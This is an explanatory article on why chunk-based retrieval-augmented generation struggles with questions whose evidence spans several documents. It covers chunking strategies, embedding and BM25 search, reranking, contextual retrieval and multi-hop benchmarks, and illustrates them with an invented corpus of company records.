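# The limits of chunk-based retrieval for questions that span many documents

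## How chunk-based retrieval works and what it assumes

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) uses a language model to answer questions about a collection of documents. A search program finds text in the collection, or corpus, that seems relevant to the question and passes it to the model, which uses it to write an answer. Most of these systems first cut every document into chunks, passages of roughly a hundred to several hundred tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and then fetch only the few chunks that best match the question. The model receives none of the remaining text, so its answer can miss a fact that is in the corpus.

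### Where the design came from and why it persists

*Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) gave the method its name. They cut a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million chunks of 100 words each and trained a language model together with a search component that returned 5 or 10 chunks per question. The model read each returned chunk in a separate pass and then combined the resulting probabilities. One of their two versions also assumed that a single chunk was responsible for the whole answer, which works well enough for trivia questions. Systems today usually put all the returned chunks into one prompt so the model can combine them, but the search step has changed less.

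Part of the appeal was that replacing the corpus could update the system without retraining it. Lewis and colleagues asked their system who held each of 82 political offices that had changed hands between December 2016 and December 2018. It named 70% of the 2016 leaders correctly with the 2016 Wikipedia, and 68% of the 2018 leaders with the 2018 Wikipedia. When the Wikipedia copy and the leaders came from different years, accuracy fell to 12% for one pairing and 4% for the other.

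The survey *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes RAG as the default way to give a model knowledge from outside its training, such as a client's files or yesterday's news. The alternative, further training, requires access to the model's weights, which many commercial providers do not give, and can damage the model's existing abilities.

The other alternative is to give the model all the text. Context windows, the largest amounts of text that models can take in at once, have grown from 128,000 tokens in GPT-4 to 10 million in Llama 4 Scout, but *ChunkRank* (2026) points out that cost still rises with length. Some collections are also still too large to fit. The copy of Wikipedia that Lewis and colleagues used held about 2.1 billion words, some two hundred times what even the 10-million-token window can hold. Where the evidence does fit,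 reading it all tends to work better. Tang and colleagues cite a comparison in which a long-context model beat retrieval by 3.6 to 13.1% on average but cost much more, and retrieval is still used largely because of its lower cost.

### From documents to an answer

An invented corpus of n documents, where n is 1,000, illustrates the steps. Each document is a record of about 600 tokens of prose on a different company. It gives the company's name, head office, founding year, chief executive, products and main supplier, then describes its past year. One record contains the sentence "The chief executive of Tarn Valley Brewing is Maria Osei." A user asks, "Who is the boss of Tarn Valley Brewing?"

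Before it receives any questions, the system in this example splits each record into two chunks of about 300 tokens, making 2,000 chunks in total. Chunk size and overlap vary a good deal in practice. *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compares chunks of 80 to 140 tokens with no overlap, while OpenAI's *Vector Stores* reference gives a default of 800 tokens, with 400 shared between neighbouring chunks. Overlap makes a sentence near a cut more likely to appear whole in at least one chunk.

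Next, an embedding model turns each chunk into an embedding, a list of d numbers (a vector) that represents the whole chunk, whatever it contains. Training adjusts the model so that texts with similar meanings get nearby vectors. *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues, 2020) describes a system with d = 768, which Lewis and colleagues adopted. The *Systems-Level Analysis* uses 384. The system then stores the vectors in an index, a data structure that can find the nearest ones quickly.

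When the question arrives, the system embeds it as well and compares its vector q with the vector c of every chunk, or uses an approximate search that skips most of them. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

cos(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

The numerator is the dot product, q₁c₁ + q₂c₂ + … + q_d c_d, and the denominator multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means a closer match. Suppose d is 2. The question has the vector (0.6, 0.8), the chunk naming Maria Osei has (0.8, 0.6), and a chunk about a shipping firm has (0.96, −0.28). All three vectors have length 1, so the cosine is just the dot product. It is 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 for the Osei chunk and 0.576 − 0.224 = 0.352 for the shipping chunk. Many systems scale every vector to length 1 in advance so that they only have to compute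 the dot product.

Karpukhin and colleagues acknowledge that a network that processes the question and chunk together could measure how well they match more precisely. They embed the two separately so that the system can compute all the chunk vectors ahead of time. Running a large network over each of 21 million chunks for every question would be far too slow.

The system sorts the chunks by score and returns the k highest, a step known as top-k retrieval. In the company corpus, k will be 10. *Query-Adaptive Semantic Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a typical last step, with k set to 5, in which the program joins the returned chunks in document order, puts them in a prompt with the question, and tells GPT-5 to answer based on that context. Commercial defaults can be higher. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search*, documentation for a service that the company scheduled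 to close in August 2026, gives a default of up to 20 chunks of 800 tokens each, which fills the 16,000-token budget for most models. Some systems also drop chunks below a minimum score, though OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide warns that a high threshold may exclude useful ones.

Chunk-based retrieval works for the brewery question. The chunk naming Maria Osei ranks first. The other nine retrieved chunks are the second half of the brewery's record and chunks about other brewers, which do little harm. The model reads about 3,000 of the corpus's 600,000 tokens, or 0.5%, and gives the right name. The full corpus would not have fit in GPT-5's 272,000-token context window.

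### Keyword search and reranking

The brewery's record never uses the word "boss", but an embedding can match "boss" to "chief executive" because they mean nearly the same thing. Karpukhin and colleagues give a similar example, a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings* whose answer is in a sentence about the "villain Sauron". Keyword search has trouble when the wording differs like this, but it works well for names such as "Tarn Valley" and is still a standard retrieval method.

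The usual keyword formula is BM25, which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, derive and explain. For each word t that the question and the chunk share, it adds

w(t) · f / (f + a(1 − b + b · L/L̄))

to the chunk's score. The weight w(t) is larger for words that few texts in the corpus contain, so "Tarn" counts for far more than "the". The number of times the word occurs in the chunk is f, and the fraction flattens as f grows: with a set to 1.2 and a chunk of average length, ten occurrences earn slightly less than twice what one occurrence earns. L is the chunk's length and L̄ the average length, so b controls how far the formula discounts matches in long texts. The settings a and b come from experiment, since the theory gives no values for them.

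Whether embeddings or BM25 works better depends on the dataset. On Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, Karpukhin and colleagues found that embedding search returned a chunk containing the answer in its top 20 results for 78.4% of questions, compared with 59.1% for BM25. On SQuAD, BM25 did better, with 68.8% to 63.2% for embeddings. The people who wrote SQuAD's questions were looking at the passage as they wrote, so they tended to repeat its words. Many systems run both searches and merge the two rankings. Tang and colleagues call this hybrid search a robust default because the two methods fail in different cases.

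With a reranker, the first search fetches a longer list of candidates, perhaps 100. A slower model then reads the question together with each candidate, scores the pair, and keeps the best k. This comparison is finer than the first search but too slow to run on the whole corpus. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) reports a significant gain from reranking, with the right article almost always among the final chunks, in a test where each question concerned one article and the search query included that article's title and author. The gain depends on the reranker using information that the first search did not. When the *Systems-Level Analysis* reranked chunks by embedding similarity, much the same signal that had fetched them, the effect was small. A reranker also cannot recover a chunk that the first search did not fetch.

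### Three assumptions

Retrieval worked well for the brewery question for three reasons. First, the question alone was enough to identify the needed chunk, because both named the company and concerned who runs it. Second, the evidence set (the documents needed to answer a question correctly) contained only one document, so it fitted easily within k. Third, the chunk kept its meaning outside its document because the sentence named the company in full.

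A small change to the question or the record breaks each of these assumptions. Suppose the user asks where Tarn Valley Brewing's main supplier has its head office. The supplier's record has the answer, but it may not mention the brewery or beer, and the question doesn't name the supplier. If the user asks for every company with a head office in Portugal and there are 140 of them, ten chunks cannot hold them all. And if the second half of a record begins "It closed the plant in March", the chunk no longer shows which company closed a plant. In 2020, Karpukhin and colleagues guarded against this last problem by putting the title of the Wikipedia article at the start of every chunk.

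The first assumption, that a document's relevance can be judged without reference to other documents, is much older than language models. Ranking by relevance rests on the probability ranking principle, the idea that a search system does best when it lists documents in order of their probability of being relevant. *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR* (Robertson, 1977) showed that the principle holds under certain assumptions and fails without them. Robertson identified the main problem as treating each document independently of the rest. Three decades later, Robertson and Zaragoza still built BM25 on this assumption, though they called it "at the least arguable" because a user may see why one document matters only after reading another.

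Cosine similarity also compares the question with one chunk at a time, without considering the other chunks. The ten highest-scoring chunks may therefore all repeat one fact, while a lower-scoring chunk holds the missing half of the answer. A reranker that scores one question-chunk pair at a time has the same limitation.

Common retrieval metrics can hide a failure to find all the evidence. Karpukhin and colleagues count a search as successful if at least one of the k returned chunks contains the answer, which is sensible when one chunk is enough. For questions that draw on several documents, recall, the share of the evidence set that retrieval returns, is more informative. If a question needs m documents and the system returns one of them, recall is 1/m, however high that document ranked. The k chunks can come from at most k documents, so recall cannot exceed k/m when m is larger than k.

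### How the evidence grows with the corpus

Whether the needed chunks fit within k depends on the question and, for some questions, on the size of the corpus. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) sort tasks by how much more material a system must process as the input gets longer. They developed the scheme for tests of how models handle long inputs, including OOLONG, but it applies just as well to a corpus behind a search index.

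A constant question needs the same amount of evidence however large the corpus becomes. The brewery question needs one record out of 1,000 and would need one out of a million. The search gets harder as the corpus grows, because more records compete for the ten places, but a good enough search can still succeed. A question that takes several steps and three records is also constant. Zhang and colleagues put BrowseComp-Plus, a test of hard research questions that each require several documents, in this class. Retrieval can still fail on such questions if one of the records cannot be recognised as relevant from the question alone. Search agents, which are language models that search repeatedly and choose each new query after reading the last results, have an obvious advantage on these questions.

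Linear questions, such as "How many of the companies have their head office in Portugal?", need evidence that grows in proportion to the corpus. With 140 matching records and k at 10, recall cannot exceed 10/140, about 7%, even if every returned chunk is a correct match. If the corpus grows tenfold to 10,000 records with the same share in Portugal, the ceiling drops to 0.7%. Better embeddings cannot raise this ceiling. A larger k can, but k must then grow with the corpus, which erodes the efficiency gain that justified retrieval. Even with a large k, the system must establish that none of the unreturned records match before it can be sure of the count. An ordinary database query would give the answer if every head office were already recorded in a column, but here the facts are in prose.

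A quadratic question requires comparing every record with every other. "Which two companies have the most similar products?" involves n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or 499,500 for the 1,000 records. Ten times as many records would make about a hundred times as many pairs, but only ten times as many documents to read. Some questions about pairs can be answered without comparing every pair. To find companies that share a main supplier, a program can go through the records once, note each supplier, and sort the list. Similar products are harder to find because one record may describe "craft ales" and another "small-batch beer", with no shared label to sort by. A system could compare embeddings to narrow down the candidates, but it might discard the right pair before any model has read the two records together.

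## Facts cut apart by chunk boundaries: tests of better chunking

Some facts become hard to find before anyone has asked a question, when the system cuts the documents into chunks. Suppose that the record of Tarn Valley Brewing, in the invented corpus of 1,000 companies, includes this passage:

> Tarn Valley Brewing's results for 2025 leave out the Keld bottling plant, which the company sold in March. Revenue rose 6% to £41 million.

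If the cut between the record's two chunks falls after "March", the name, the year and the condition end up in one chunk and the figure in the other. When a user asks how much Tarn Valley Brewing's revenue grew in 2025, the first chunk matches the company and the year but lacks the figure. The second has the figure, but little in it may point to the brewery, so it competes with revenue sentences from 999 other records. If the search returns it anyway, the language model may be unable to identify the company. Even if it guesses correctly, its answer will leave out the condition about the plant.

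Anthropic's post *Introducing Contextual Retrieval* (2024) gives a similar example from financial filings, in which a chunk reads "The company's revenue grew by 3% over the previous quarter" without naming the company or the quarter. *Context is Gold to find the Gold Passage* (2025) uses the sentence "He became emperor in 1804", which a search for Napoleon may well miss if a chunk boundary separates it from his name.

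Overlap between neighbouring chunks helps only when the missing words lie close to the cut, and the repeated text takes up room. *Chunk Recomputation under Real Document Revisions* (2026) compares chunking methods under the same limit on how much text they can return. On English articles, overlaps of 32 and 64 tokens lowered recall of the evidence by 3.0 and 3.9 percentage points compared with no overlap, though the 3.0-point loss could be due to chance. On Chinese articles, overlap made almost no difference.

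### Chunk size

The simplest remedy is to use larger chunks. A 600-token chunk would hold the brewery's whole record, so the figure and the name would stay together. But the chunk would still have only one vector, which would have to represent the head office, the products and the sale of the plant as well as the revenue.

Many embedding models compute a chunk's vector as the average of its tokens' vectors. As an idealised case, suppose that a chunk gives equal space to s unrelated subjects, whose vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. A question that matches one subject exactly then has a cosine similarity of 1/√s with the chunk, which is 1 for one subject, 0.5 for four and 0.33 for nine. A short chunk only loosely related to the question, with a cosine of 0.6, would outrank the four-subject chunk that holds the answer.

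*Lost in a Single Vector* (2026) measures this blurring with facts planted in texts of more than 4,000 tokens. With one vector per text, the right text was among the top ten results for 27% of questions in one test and 30% in another. When the system combined evidence from 256-token chunks instead, the figures rose to 100% and 89%.

The best chunk size depends on the questions. In *Rethinking Chunk Size For Long-Document Retrieval*, Bhat, Rudat and colleagues (2025) tested sizes from 64 to 1,024 tokens on six datasets. On SQuAD, where answers average about 4 tokens, the top-ranked chunk contained the answer for 64% of questions with the smallest chunks and 39% with the largest. On TechQA, a set of technical questions whose answers average 47 tokens, the share rose from 5% with the smallest chunks to 62% with the largest.

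These comparisons favour large chunks, since one chunk of 1,024 tokens holds sixteen times as much text as one of 64. The same results allow a fairer comparison between four 64-token chunks and one 256-token chunk, which hold the same amount of text. The four small chunks do better on SQuAD (86% to 57%), but the single larger chunk does better on TechQA (40% to 14%). Part of the TechQA result may be due to chunk boundaries splitting the answers, since a 47-token answer that starts at a random place fits entirely inside a 64-token chunk only about 28% of the time.

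The best chunk size also depends on the embedding model. On COVID-QA, a set of biomedical questions, Stella ranked the answer first most often when chunks were 64 tokens long, and Snowflake when they were 1,024 tokens long. A common compromise is to search small chunks but give the language model a larger passage around each match. This helps the language model once the search has found the right place, but the search still has to rank small chunks that may lack a name or a date.

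### Choosing where to cut

Other methods keep chunks at a moderate size and try to cut in better places. Semantic chunking embeds each sentence, compares it with the next one, and cuts where the similarity drops unusually far, on the assumption that the subject changes there. LumberChunker asks a language model to find the changes of subject. Both methods can keep neighbouring sentences together, but they don't help much when the company's name appears several pages before the figure, because chunks of moderate size have to put a cut between them.

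In *A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity*, Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn (2026) tested 36 ways of splitting documents in six subject areas with five embedding models and found large differences. Groups of two paragraphs scored 0.459 on nDCG@5, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant chunks near the top of the first five results. Fixed-size chunks scored 0.244, but they were only 100 characters long, roughly one or two lines of print, so much of the gap may come from size alone.

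Against fixed-size chunks of ordinary length, the advantage mostly disappears. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Chunk-Then-Embed*, searched six collections with four embedding models. Plain paragraphs scored highest with three of the models, and fixed chunks of 256 tokens scored highest with the fourth. LumberChunker usually came close, but it processed about one document per second, compared with 1,854 for paragraph splitting. But when the task was to find a passage within one known book, LumberChunker beat paragraph splitting by 18 to 23%.

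In *Chunking Methods on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Śmigielski, Rajkowski and colleagues (2026) compared the final answers, which a language model graded from 1 to 5. Answers from fixed-size chunks averaged 3.76, and those from a recursive form of semantic chunking averaged 3.86. Fiction was also the exception here, with the average rising from 3.30 to 3.65 on GutenQA, a set of questions about classic books, while SQuAD showed no gain. Fixed-size splitting took less than a second per dataset. LumberChunker ran past the 48-hour limit on seven of the eleven dataset versions.

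### Putting the context back

Contextual retrieval, the method in Anthropic's post, keeps the same chunk boundaries and adds the missing context to each chunk. A language model receives the whole document and one chunk, and writes 50 to 100 tokens that place the chunk within the document. For the brewery, it might write, "From Tarn Valley Brewing's 2025 results, which exclude the Keld plant." The system puts this text in front of the chunk before embedding it and adding it to the BM25 index.

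Anthropic tested the method on computer code, fiction and scientific papers, and measured the share of relevant documents missing from the top 20 chunks. Added context cut this failure rate from 5.7% to 3.7% with embedding search alone. Adding BM25 search over the same enriched chunks lowered it to 2.9%, and adding a reranker that chose 20 chunks from 150 lowered it to 1.9%. Only the first drop isolates the effect of the context, because the 5.7% baseline used neither BM25 nor a reranker. Adding a generic document summary to the chunks helped very little. Anthropic estimated that the method costs about one dollar per million tokens of documents.

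Late chunking adds the context to the vectors instead. An embedding model first reads the whole document, or as much of it as fits in its window, and computes a vector h_t for each token t that also reflects the surrounding text. Only then does the system divide the tokens into chunks. The vector of a chunk c is the average over its |c| tokens:

v(c) = (1/|c|) Σ h_t, summed over the tokens t in c

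The vector for "Revenue rose 6%" can therefore partly reflect the company's name and the year. But the language model still receives the bare sentence, so late chunking can help the search find the figure without helping the model identify whose revenue it is. Contextual retrieval can do both if the system passes the added words to the model with the chunk.

Zhou and colleagues found that late chunking improved search scores across a collection by 3 to 6% on average, depending on the embedding model. Most of the gain came from chunks that held a single isolated fact. Whole paragraphs gained almost nothing, probably because many of the test documents were only one paragraph long. Within a single book, late chunking lowered the scores by 4 to 53%. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the chunks of one document had become too similar to distinguish in a search.

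Training may reduce that problem. *Context is Gold* proposes training the embedding model on a weighted sum of two penalties, λL_seq + (1 − λ)L_batch. L_seq penalizes confusing the right chunk with others from the same document, and L_batch penalizes confusing it with chunks from other documents. The trained model did better on questions that required context and no worse on ordinary ones.

*When Is Complex Chunking Worth It?* (Caspari, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), the largest comparison, found little reason to use any of these methods. It tested eight ways of chunking with three embedding models on collections of up to six million documents. The table shows recall at k = 100, in percent, for a collection of one million web documents.

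| Method | Gemma | Qwen | Snowflake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 512-token chunks | 57.1 | 56.7 | 54.2 |
| Document title added to each chunk | 57.3 | 55.3 | 54.7 |
| Document summary added to each chunk | 55.6 | 54.9 | 55.1 |
| Semantic chunking | 48.0 | 52.4 | 46.9 |
| Late chunking | 50.5 | 48.0 | 48.4 |

Contextual retrieval was too slow for Caspari and colleagues to run on this collection. On 10,000 documents, its recall ranged from 0.6 points below that of plain chunks to 1.3 points above. With a language model that writes 100 tokens per second, it processed 0.26 documents per second, so a million documents would take about 44 days. Caspari and colleagues recommend plain chunks as the default, preceded by the document's title if it has one. Adding the title takes almost no extra computation and tends to improve the order of the top results, but barely changes recall at 100.

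Their scoring may hide some of the benefit of context, because it counted any chunk from the right document as a success. A search for the brewery question would succeed by returning the chunk with the name and the year, even though the revenue figure is in the other chunk. *Context is Gold* raises a further objection, that standard benchmarks mostly use passages that make sense on their own. Its own tests include articles on football and geography in which a language model removed the subject's name from every chunk but the first. Ordinary embedding search did much worse as the names were removed, while the contextual methods held up. This is good evidence that the contextual methods work where context is missing. But because the names were removed on purpose, the experiment provides little evidence of how common the problem is in ordinary collections.

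### Headings and page layout

In manuals, contracts and regulations, the missing context is often in a heading. A paragraph that grants "30 days" may depend on the heading "Home leave" two pages earlier. *Three Sides of Retrieval* (Chong, 2026) describes a system that collects each document's headings from its bookmarks, or from font sizes and spacing, and embeds them in a separate index. For each question, it finds up to three matching headings and loads the full pages of those sections, up to five pages in total. The language model reads these pages along with the usual chunks.

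Chong tested this on 24 questions about eight institutional documents. A language model graded the answers on a scale from 1 to 5, and the average grade rose from 3.72 to 4.04. Some of the gain may have come from the extra pages supplying more text, since the test did not compare them with an equal amount of text from other chunks. The gain was smallest on the two types of question that had motivated the design, those that needed several sections under a common heading and those about long sections without subheadings. In a separate test with eight questions, the grade rose from 2.83 to 4.33 for the 118-page United Nations staff rules but fell from 4.17 to 3.83 for a 48-page software guide.

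In *M3DocDep*, Shin, Park and colleagues (2026) kept chunk lengths more nearly equal, with a limit of 550 tokens for every method and k at 4. Their system analyses page images to match text blocks to headings and captions to tables. It then cuts along this structure, keeps tables with their captions, and labels each chunk with its section and pages. On contracts, reports and scanned forms, the quality of the search results rose by 1 to 15% and the answer score by 5 to 15%. It makes sense that layout helps most with such documents, because a table without its caption is like the brewery's figure without the brewery's name.

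Chunking by document structure can also make the index smaller. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies For Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Oil and Gas Enterprise Documents* (2026) reports 911 chunks for a structure-aware method and 10,685 for semantic chunking on the same material. Searches averaged 431 milliseconds with the smaller index and 846 milliseconds with the larger one.

### Merging several documents into one chunk

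All of these methods work on one document at a time. Stankovic (2026), in *Cross-Document Topic-Aligned Chunking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, instead combines what the whole corpus contains on a topic into a new text. The system splits the documents into paragraphs of about 150 tokens, and a language model lists the topics in each one. The system merges topics with nearly identical descriptions. A second model then classifies each paragraph as relevant or irrelevant to each topic. A third model combines the relevant paragraphs into one account per topic, and the system indexes these accounts, splitting any that exceed 1,000 tokens.

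One of Stankovic's examples concerns how long financial firms in Dubai must keep customer records. The original law requires six years, a 2019 amendment extends this to eight, and a federal rule sets ten for citizens of the United Arab Emirates. With semantic chunking, the search returned disconnected fragments, and the model's answer was "six years, with some exceptions for UAE nationals". The merged chunk contained all three rules, and the model gave them correctly.

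Stankovic also tested the method on HotpotQA, a set of questions that mostly require facts from two Wikipedia articles. With k at 5, the method's faithfulness was 0.93, compared with 0.83 for contextual retrieval, 0.78 for semantic chunking and 0.64 for fixed-size chunks. With k at 3, it was still 0.91, while contextual retrieval dropped to 0.74.

Faithfulness is the share of claims in an answer that the retrieved chunks support. It does not measure whether the answer is correct or complete. A claim still counts as faithful if it repeats a mistake the language model made while merging the paragraphs, and an answer that omits half of what the user asked for can still score 1. Stankovic does not report accuracy against HotpotQA's reference answers. The share of necessary information that appeared in the retrieved chunks was 0.97 for merged chunks and 0.86 for contextual retrieval, which suggests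 that more of the needed facts reached the model with merged chunks.

Bringing documents together probably doesn't explain the whole gain. On questions that needed only one article, merged chunks still scored 0.93, compared with 0.85 for contextual retrieval. When the system joined the relevant paragraphs without rewriting them, faithfulness fell to 0.82, slightly below contextual retrieval. Much of the gain in faithfulness therefore seems to come from the rewriting, perhaps because a model can more easily stay close to one coherent account. The results on a collection of 847 legal documents are more persuasive, because people checked the citations in a sample of 100 answers. Citation accuracy was 0.93 with merged chunks and 0.74 with contextual retrieval.

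A more basic limitation of merged chunks is that the system chooses their topics before any question arrives. "Data retention requirements" was an obvious topic in a collection of laws, and it matched the question. In the company corpus, the system might produce accounts of brewing and of plant closures. These would help answer which plants closed in 2025, but not where Tarn Valley Brewing's main supplier has its head office, unless one account happened to cover both companies and keep both details. No system could write an account for each of the 499,500 possible pairs of companies.

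Broad topics run into the length limit. An account of companies in Portugal would draw on 140 records. Even one 150-token paragraph from each would total 21,000 tokens, so the account would have to omit most of the detail or be split again. Preparation is also expensive. For the legal collection, comparing 180 topics with 4,200 paragraphs took 756,000 relevance judgements, and the total cost was about $420, compared with $78 for contextual retrieval. When a document changes, the system has to rewrite every account that used it. Graph indexes and corpus summaries, which a later section covers, also organise a corpus before the questions are known.

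### What would remain if every document stayed whole

We can separate the damage done by splitting from other failures by imagining a system that never cuts a document but can still find each one by its best passage. The brewery's revenue figure would then come with the brewery's name, the year and the condition about the Keld plant. Captions would stay with their tables, and rules about leave would stay with their headings. Better chunking can restore this context because the missing words are in the same document. Sometimes adding a title or a sentence of context is enough.

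The Dubai question would remain difficult. A model that read the entire original law would still answer six years, because the correction is in a separate amendment. The search has to return that amendment too. It may do so, since both texts concern record retention, but keeping the law whole doesn't make that more likely.

Retrieving whole documents would not be enough to count the companies with a head office in Portugal either, because ten complete records cover only ten companies. A later section covers GlobalQA, a test that compares chunks with whole documents on questions of this kind.

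The question about the brewery's supplier could still fail as well, because the supplier's record, even when kept whole, might not mention the brewery. The system would first have to read the brewery's record to learn which name to search for.

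## Questions answered in steps: multi-hop tests

The question about Tarn Valley Brewing's supplier is a multi-hop question, meaning a system answers it in steps because one document supplies the name needed to find the next. Researchers have built large sets of such questions from Wikipedia and used them to measure how often a single search misses the later documents and how much additional searches help.

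### One question, one search

MuSiQue is a set of about 25,000 questions that take two to four steps to answer. "What county is Erik Hort's birthplace a part of?" takes two. The article on Hort gives his birthplace as Montebello, New York, and the article on Montebello gives the county.

In *From RAG to Memory*, Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues (2025) used a leading embedding model, NV-Embed-v2, to search a corpus of 11,656 passages for ones relevant to this question. The article on Hort came first. Horton Park in Minnesota came second and the English county of Hertfordshire third, apparently because their names resemble "Hort". The article on Montebello was not in the top three. The question doesn't contain the word "Montebello", and an article about a place has little reason to mention Erik Hort. Its only link to the question is that it concerns a place in a county, as do thousands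 of other articles. Once a system has read the article on Hort, it can search for Montebello by name, and this second search is as easy as the one for the brewery's chief executive.

HotpotQA, the older set on which Stankovic tested merged chunks, has many questions of the same kind. One is "Which team does the player named 2015 Diamond Head Classic's MVP play for?" The paragraph on the tournament names Buddy Hield, and the paragraph on Hield names the Sacramento Kings. The paragraph on Hield shares the word "player" with the question but none of the question's names.

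Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *HotpotQA*, measured how this affects a system's answers. They gave a model ten paragraphs per question, first the two right ones mixed with eight wrong ones, then ten that a keyword search had picked out of more than five million. On questions linked by a name like Hield's, the F1 score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 59.1 to 30.4. Other questions compare two things, such as whether the bands LostAlone and Guster had the same number of members. Those usually name both subjects, and the score fell only from 55.1 to 50.7.

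### How MuSiQue blocks shortcuts

Some HotpotQA questions seem to need two steps but can be answered in one. One asks for the famous satirical novel by the writer of *Armageddon in Retrospect*. A model should first identify Kurt Vonnegut and then find the novel. But the supplied paragraphs mention only one person best known for a satirical novel, so a model can skip the first step. *MuSiQue* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2021) reports that a model limited to a single paragraph still scored 64.8 on HotpotQA, where people scored 84.5.

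MuSiQue is a set of multi-step questions designed to be hard to answer by skipping steps. It combines single-step questions from five existing datasets. Two questions could be joined if the answer to the first was a named entity that appeared in the second, and longer chains were made by joining more. For example, "What currency is used where Billy Giles died?" takes three steps: finding that Giles died in Belfast, that Belfast is in Northern Ireland, and that Northern Ireland uses the pound sterling.

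Two filters then removed pairs that a model could answer without following both steps. For the first question of each pair, Trivedi and colleagues withheld the paragraph and dropped the question if trained models could still answer it. For the second, they deleted the linking name and supplied the right paragraph along with nine similar ones. They removed the pair if the models still found the answer, because this showed that the link was unnecessary. 26.5% of the second questions passed this filter. Paid workers turned the remaining chains into natural questions.

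Each finished question comes with 20 paragraphs. The wrong ones are mostly hard to spot because they come from the same pool as the right ones, and each could be the evidence for another question. The single-paragraph model scored 32.0 on MuSiQue, while people scored 78.0. The same model scored 59.2 on a version made without the two filters. However, the first filter could catch only what the models of 2021 had memorised, and later models have memorised much more of Wikipedia.

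### The arithmetic of a chain

Suppose each step of a chain succeeds with probability r, independently of the others. A chain of h steps then succeeds with probability r^h. If r is 0.8, two steps succeed with probability 0.64, three with 0.51 and four with 0.41. To complete four steps 80% of the time, a system would need an r of about 0.95.

Trivedi and colleagues tested a model that splits each question into steps and answers them in order. Its F1 score was 57.9 on two-step questions, 47.9 on three-step questions and 28.1 on four-step questions. If we treat 57.9% as r², r is 0.76, and the formula gives 44% for three steps and 34% for four. The actual scores roughly match, although F1 is not a probability and the model was given the 20 paragraphs, so these were mostly failures of reading. A second model, which answered without splitting the question, scored about 42 regardless of the number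 of steps.

The formula assumes that steps succeed independently, which isn't true when questions differ in difficulty. If r is 1 for half the questions and 0.6 for the other half, the average is still 0.8, but four-step chains succeed 56% of the time instead of 41%. The formula also fails when a model can guess the last step without the others, because its chance of success then doesn't fall as the chain gets longer.

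A system can also notice a failed step and try again. *State-Centric Decision Process* (2026) describes a system that checks the result of every step, keeps the steps that pass and replans the rest, and tests it on MuSiQue with BM25 as the search method. If a system caught every failure and had one independent second try at each step, r would rise from 0.8 to 0.96, and four steps would succeed 85% of the time. Catching the failures is the hard part, because a search for the wrong Montebello still returns a plausible county.

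### Counting only complete evidence

Most retrieval scores give partial credit for finding one of two needed documents. *HistoriQA-ThirdRepublic* (Pellet, Perez and Puren, 2026) also reports how often a search returned all the needed documents. Its corpus consists of French parliamentary debates from 1887 and two newspapers' reports on them. A language model wrote 897 questions from single passages and 885 from pairs of passages, and a historian checked them.

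With k at 3, embedding search returned all the evidence for 67.8% of the single-passage questions and 15.5% of the two-passage questions. With k at 10, the figures rose to 76.4% and 37.5%. A reranker lowered the two-passage result at k = 3 from 15.5% to 12.5%.

Having to find two passages instead of one can't by itself explain a result as low as 15.5%, because squaring 67.8% gives 46%. Each passage was also harder to find. Average recall on the two-passage questions was 35.9%. Squaring that gives 12.9%, close to the 15.5% that Pellet and colleagues observed.

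Many of these questions are not chains, though. One asks for the positions of both newspapers on military service for people born in France to foreign parents. Because it names both papers, a system could write a query for each before reading anything. A single query has to match two differently written texts at once, and those texts compete with the debates, which make up most of the corpus. When both passages came from newspapers, the search returned the pair for only 1.3% of questions at k = 3. The scoring also counts only the passages used to write the question, although others may support the same answer. The test is good evidence that one search often returns only part of the evidence needed, but weaker evidence about questions that omit a name the system must find first.

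### Alternating reasoning and search

The most direct fix is to search again after reading the first results. In *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), who had also built MuSiQue, describe IRCoT, a method that does this without extra training. It first searches with the question. A language model reads the results and writes one sentence of reasoning, which becomes the next query. The system adds the new paragraphs to the old ones, and the model writes another sentence. This continues until the model gives an answer or reaches eight steps. In a final call, the model answers the question from all the collected paragraphs.

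One example of a multi-hop question is "In which country was the roller coaster Lost Gravity manufactured?" The article on the ride doesn't give the country, but the model can use it to write that Mack Rides made the coaster. A search with that sentence can then find the article on Mack Rides.

Trivedi and colleagues compared IRCoT with a single search, using BM25 for both and allowing each at most 15 paragraphs. With GPT-3 writing the reasoning, recall rose by 11.3 percentage points on HotpotQA, 12.5 on MuSiQue and 22.6 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, a set composed with hand-written rules. Because both methods had the same paragraph limit, it is unlikely that the gain came simply from reading more text. Answer scores rose by 7.1, 7.1 and 13.2 points respectively. The gain depends on the quality of the reasoning, however. When the smaller Flan-T5-XXL wrote it, recall on MuSiQue rose by only 3.5 points.

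A wrong name early in the chain can make every later step wrong. Another question asks for the castle in the birthplace of the performer of *A Collection 1984–1989*. Without any search, GPT-3 attributed the album to the band The The, gave London as the birthplace and answered the Tower of London. With IRCoT, it identified the performer as Jane Siberry, her birthplace as Toronto and the castle as Casa Loma. Searching at each step gives the model a chance to get the name right before using it in the next step, but requires a separate model call for every sentence.

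### Training a model to search

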